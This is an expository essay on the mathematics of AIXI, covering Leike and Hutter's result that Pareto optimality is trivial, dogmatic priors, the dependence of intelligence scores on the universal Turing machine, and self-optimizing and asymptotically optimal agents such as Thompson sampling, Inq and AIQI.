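The table with three environments shows how a no-free-lunch result differs from Leike and Hutter's theorem. If each environment has a weight of 1/3, all three actions have a mixture value of 1/3, which is a simple no-free-lunch result. With weights of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, the tie disappears, but still no action dominates another. Leike and Hutter's theorem involves no average, and it makes policies incomparable rather than equal. If two policies have different values in some environment, each beats the other in at least one environment.

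Equal averages are a stronger finding than the absence of dominance. If two policies have the same average under positive weights, neither can dominate the other, since the dominating policy would have the higher average. But the table shows that two policies can have different averages without either dominating. Equal averages also require much more of the class. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a finite set of functions: all must be equally likely, and shuffling any function's values among its inputs must always produce another function in the set. They add that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. No uniform prior exists over all computable environments, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add to 1.

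A common reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Wolpert agrees that the theorems are no argument for a uniform distribution, but denies that this settles anything. An algorithm performs well to the extent that it fits the actual distribution of problems, so its defender has to argue for a distribution that favours it. For the same reason, Wolpert objects that attempts to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory, the source of AIXI's preference for short programs, simply assume a particular prior. Pareto optimality had looked like a way to recommend AIXI without defending a prior.

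### How recent papers describe AIXI

Ten years after the triviality theorem, Pareto optimality still appears in lists of AIXI's merits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, extends AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. In an appendix, they write that the Bayes-optimal agent for a general class has "a few nice properties such as Pareto optimality and self-optimization", citing Hutter's 2002 paper, and that AIXI "satisfies the same nice optimality results". The passage then cites Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper for priors that make AIXI behave badly, but does not mention that every policy is Pareto optimal.

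Both statements are true as far as Pareto optimality is concerned. The first can be informative, because a general class might be as narrow as the two-coin class. The second gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that does nothing, but a reader who doesn't know the 2015 theorem would probably take it as praise.

Other recent descriptions avoid the problem. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as maximising expected reward averaged over all computable environments, "weighted by the universal prior", which at least makes the dependence on a prior explicit. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than reward, is more cautious, stating that "it is difficult to prove objective optimality or convergence guarantees" for agents meant to succeed in a vast range of environments.

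## Other criteria for calling AIXI optimal

The abstract of the 2015 paper makes a broader claim than Theorem 18, saying that the results undermine "all existing optimality properties for AIXI". These also include balanced Pareto optimality, self-optimization and asymptotic optimality. Of these three, the paper's new results mainly concern balanced Pareto optimality. Researchers already knew of serious problems with the other two.

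### Balanced Pareto optimality and the Legg-Hutter score

Balanced Pareto optimality gives an improbable environment little influence, because each environment counts only in proportion to its prior weight. A policy $\pi$ has the property if, for every rival $\tilde\pi$,

$$\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \left(V_\nu^{\pi} - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\right) \ge 0.$$

By linearity, the sum equals $V_\xi^\pi - V_\xi^{\tilde\pi}$, so AIXI meets the condition by definition. (AIXI's definition is slightly stricter, since it also requires the best choice after histories that AIXI itself would never produce.)

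In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of machine intelligence based on how well an agent does across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighing more. In the notation used here, the score of a policy is

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi.$$

Leike explains in the thesis that "balanced Pareto optimal", "Bayes-optimal from the start" and "maximally intelligent" describe the same policies. AIXI gets the top score, but this follows directly from how AIXI and the score are defined.

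Unlike Pareto optimality, the score does rank policies. Hutter also derived a limit on how much another policy can outperform AIXI. If the policy does worse than AIXI in only one environment $\lambda$, by an amount $\Delta$, then in any other environment $\eta$ it can do better by at most $\Delta\, w_\lambda / w_\eta$. If $\Delta$ is 0.0005, the gain is at most about 0.0000005 in an environment whose shortest program is ten bits shorter than that of $\lambda$, and at most about 0.5 in one whose shortest program is ten bits longer. The limit therefore allows very little gain in simple environments but barely restricts it in complicated ones. The choice of universal Turing machine determines which environments are simple.

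### The dogmatic prior

Changing the machine does limited harm to a pure predictor. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes is at most a constant factor times the length of the shortest program for the sequence, and switching machines changes that length by at most a constant. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so the data eventually correct a bad prior. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, which lets Leike and Hutter build priors that it never corrects.

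Choose any computable policy $\pi$ and a small threshold $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is a legitimate prior for AIXI, since every computable environment keeps a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

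With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the threatening environment $\nu$ starts with a hundred times the weight of $\xi$. While the agent follows $\pi$, both assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the ratio stays at a hundred to one. If AIXI considers a different action, it assigns a probability of about 0.99 to never receiving any reward again. Even if $\xi$ would give the maximum reward, deviating is worth less than 0.01, so AIXI continues with $\pi$ if doing so is worth 0.05. AIXI can only test the threat by deviating, and it has no reason to do so until the expected reward from $\pi$ falls to 0.01.

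The policy $\pi$ can be poor. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, suppose $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior then averages 1/3, while an agent that guesses at random averages 1/2. On a row of slot machines, AIXI can stay forever with any arm that gives some reward. If $\pi$ gets almost no reward, the prior eventually stops holding AIXI to it, because AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly and comes to expect less than the threshold, but by then most of the discounted reward may be gone.

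### What the dogmatic prior does to the score

Three corollaries in the 2015 paper turn this into statements about intelligence scores.

Corollary 13 shows that for any fixed measure $\Upsilon_\xi$, AIXI with some different universal prior scores within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter first prove that a computable policy can come as close as desired to the lowest score by storing the worst policy's actions for the first $k$ steps in a table. With discount weights $2^{-t}$, a 20-step table brings the score within a millionth of the lowest. They then choose a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow the table.

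Corollary 14 keeps the agent fixed and changes the measure. For any AIXI, let $\nu$ be the environment that gives reward 0 forever after that AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other first action. The new mixture gives $\nu$ weight $1-\varepsilon$ and the old mixture the remaining $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The environment $\nu$ is a buddy environment for all those other policies. In the proof of Theorem 18, it was enough that such an environment exists, but here it also has nearly all the weight.

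Corollary 15 shows that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum on the intelligence measure. This is because a dogmatic prior can make AIXI do almost exactly as well as that policy, and the same prior can be used to define the measure.

Hutter's theorem on balanced Pareto optimality still holds for each prior separately. The corollaries show that the ranking of policies is undefined until a universal Turing machine is chosen, and that almost any ranking is possible with a suitable choice.

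### Are the bad machines unnatural?

One objection is that nobody would choose a machine with a built-in threat against deviating from some arbitrary policy. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines "should be considered unnatural". They say the same of their "indifference prior", which gives all policies the same score when the agent has a finite lifetime. The machine for this prior runs no program shorter than that lifetime.

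In 2015 there was no accepted definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller had tried to find one in 2010 by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter compilers more likely, and looking for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Another option is to accept only machines that can simulate a chosen reference machine, and be simulated by it, with short compilers. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the choice to the reference machine. Judging by their figures, such a test would probably also accept the dogmatic machine if its policy is "do nothing". With a threshold of 0.001, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only about ten extra bits. In the other direction, the compiler has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold, which takes few bits when the policy is that simple.

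Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the choice of machine either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, places a prior over the universal machines and proves that the resulting predictors are exactly those that single universal machines already provide. Choosing the weights of the average therefore amounts to choosing one machine.

*From AGI to ASI* relies on balanced Pareto optimality under another name, so its guarantee also depends on the choice of universal machine. The paper, which Hutter and Legg coauthored, calls the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice". That is a fair description of the rule that shorter programs weigh more, but the rule does not determine which machine to use when measuring program length. The paper concedes that the machine may matter in practice, and suggests training approximate universal agents on as much data from interesting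 sources as possible. Such data can help if someone else collects it, but an agent with a dogmatic prior that collects its own data will collect only data that fits the dogma.

### Self-optimizing policies

An optimality property that held for every positive prior would avoid the problem of choosing a universal Turing machine. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every one of them, its value approaches the best achievable value in the long run. Hutter proved in a 2002 paper that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too, whatever the positive prior.

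The argument resembles the proof of Pareto optimality. Write $\Delta_\nu$ for the amount by which some policy $\tilde\pi$ falls short of the optimum in $\nu$. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the smallest weighted total shortfall of any policy, and its shortfall in the true environment $\mu$ is one term of that total. Hence

$$V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi^*} \le \frac{1}{w_\mu} \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \Delta_\nu,$$

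where $V_\mu^*$ is the highest value that any policy achieves in $\mu$. If all the shortfalls of $\tilde\pi$ shrink to 0, so does the right-hand side. A small prior weight $w_\mu$ slows the approach but cannot prevent it.

Hutter applies this to ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, and some policy keeps returning to every state. An agent with a lifetime of a million steps can act at random for the first 10,000, estimate how the environment works, and then act on those estimates. The exploration takes one per cent of the lifetime, and the estimates are off by about as much. Both losses shrink to 0 as the lifetime grows. For discounted reward, the result also requires the agent to look further ahead as it ages, which geometric discounting rules out.

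No policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments. Suppose an agent is in a room that gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and has a one-way door. In one environment the other side gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and in another it gives 0 forever. The agent can't tell which environment it is in without going through the door. If it goes through, it gets no further reward in the second environment, and if it stays forever, it gets only half the achievable reward in the first. No policy approaches the optimum in both, so the condition of Hutter's theorem fails and the theorem doesn't show that AIXI is self-optimizing for this class.

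The guarantee holds for an agent whose prior contains only ergodic processes, so it does not cover AIXI, even when AIXI's actual environment is ergodic. AIXI's prior also includes environments with permanent punishment. If the prior gives these enough weight, the risk of punishment can keep AIXI from exploring, even in a world where every mistake is reversible.

*Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising" in Hutter's sense, without mentioning that only a narrower class of environments satisfies the premise. Leike attributes part of the confusion to the original theorem, which did not state explicitly which policy produces the history. A Bayesian agent learns to act optimally on histories that contain enough exploration, but its own histories may not contain enough.

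### Asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality drops the comparison with the start and judges an agent from where it currently stands. Let $h_t$ be the history before step $t$, and let $V_\mu^\pi(h_t)$ be the expected discounted reward from step $t$ on, divided by the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

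$$V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The weak form requires only that the average of these gaps up to step $t$ goes to 0, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as the fraction of steps with such mistakes goes to 0. For environments that involve chance, later papers require convergence with probability 1.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI achieves the weak form, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. In Leike's version of the proof, the agent can collect a reward of 1/2 in each step or go exploring. Exploring gives no reward for so long that later rewards hardly count, and then the agent is back where it started. If AIXI explored infinitely often, its true value at those moments would approach 0, and so would its own estimate, because AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy. But this environment is deterministic and consistent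 with everything AIXI has observed, so its weight never falls below its prior weight $w_\mu$. Collecting the 1/2 therefore always has an expected value of at least $w_\mu/2$, which contradicts the estimate approaching 0. So AIXI stops exploring after some step. If the environment is changed so that exploring gives a reward of 1 forever from that step on, AIXI still doesn't explore, and its value stays about 1/2 below the optimum.

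This argument works for every positive prior, however natural. Meulemans and colleagues therefore understate the problem when they write that AIXI fails to converge for a badly chosen universal prior. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) wrongly states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment with nonzero prior probability.

Other agents achieve asymptotic optimality by exploring more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds phases of exploration to the Bayes-optimal policy and is weakly asymptotically optimal if the agent's planning horizon grows slowly enough. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for it until the remaining rewards hardly count, and then draws again. Leike proves that the expected gap between its value and the optimal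 value goes to 0 in every environment of the class. Both results hold for any prior, so asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, and it isn't trivial, since AIXI lacks it.

### The 2011 impossibility theorem and AIQI

In their 2015 list of criteria, Leike and Hutter mark strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing a theorem from Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper. Later work has achieved it, and a February 2026 paper claims a closely related property for a new agent. These results don't conflict, because the papers define "policy" differently.

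The 2011 proof uses an environment with two actions, where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With geometric discounting at $\alpha = 0.9$, an agent about to play "down" three times in a row has a value of at most about 0.36, while the optimum is 1/2. If the gap between the agent's value and the optimum goes to 0, such runs must stop after some step $T$. A second environment is identical except that after $T$ the third "down" in a row gives a reward of 1, as does every later "down". The agent never plays "down" three times in a row after $T$, so it never discovers these rewards and its value is at most 1/2, whereas always playing "down" has a value of 0.81. In general, the gap is at least 1/4.

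Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function from histories to actions, which makes it deterministic. This lets them fix $T$ in advance and build an environment around it. Suppose instead that the agent plays "up" but in each step, with probability 0.01, picks one of the two actions at random. It then plays "down" three times in a row about once in eight million steps, and keeps doing so forever, so there is no $T$. Its value in the original environment is still 0.4975, only 0.0025 below the optimum, because before each step a run of "down" that would lower its reward is only a remote possibility.

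In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) study such an agent, called AIQI. It predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action without using a model of the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random at a fixed rate. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, meaning that with probability 1 the gap eventually stays below any level above $\varepsilon$. Adjusting the agent can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem allows random actions in at most one step in a thousand.

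AIQI avoids the 2011 theorem by choosing some of its actions at random. Tolerating a gap of $\varepsilon$ would not be enough by itself, because the theorem rules out any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4 for deterministic policies. AIQI needs the tolerance because it never reduces its rate of random actions, and so always loses a little. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had already removed that loss with an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq's gap goes to 0 with probability 1 in all computable environments, provided its planning horizon is bounded.

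Kim and Lee's result requires AIQI's predictor to give positive weight to the true distribution of AIQI's own future rewards, which depends on how AIQI acts and hence on the predictor itself. Known constructions satisfy this, but they use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in the mixture. This guarantee covers only late histories, so it doesn't give AIQI a high Legg-Hutter score. They also show that AIQI need not be self-optimizing. If it learns from another policy's history, it may learn what actions are worth to that policy rather than to an agent that acts well afterwards.

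### Exploration and traps

Lattimore and Hutter pointed out a defect in asymptotic optimality in 2011. In the earlier example of the room with the door, an agent that opens the door and ends up with reward 0 forever still counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from then on and so the gap is exactly 0.

Asymptotic optimality requires exploration that makes such accidents likely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves this even for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, as long as the true environment never offers near-perfect reward. In any kind of situation that keeps recurring, the agent will carry out every computable policy for any given number of steps, infinitely often. The proof again changes the environment in a way the agent can't detect. If the agent tried some policy only $n$ times, it would miss out in an environment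 where one more attempt unlocks maximal reward. Leike and Hutter say that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Exploration can lose more reward than it gains, even without traps. Leike describes a set of slot machines with 101 arms. The first arm always pays $1-\varepsilon$, one unknown arm pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and receives 0.1 less in total than the best arm would pay. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and receives about 50 less.

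This suggests a defence of AIXI that is consistent with the negative results. The choice of machine encodes some knowledge or opinion about the world in the universal prior, and an agent that declines to explore because its prior makes exploration look too risky is acting sensibly on that opinion. This limited defence is sound, but it requires giving up the claim that AIXI is optimal regardless of the prior, and it makes the designer responsible for the prior's quality.

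A designer who has chosen a bad prior can still correct AIXI's beliefs by giving it a history in which someone else explored. One recorded deviation followed by a positive reward is enough to correct the dogmatic prior, because that reward has probability zero in the threatening environment.
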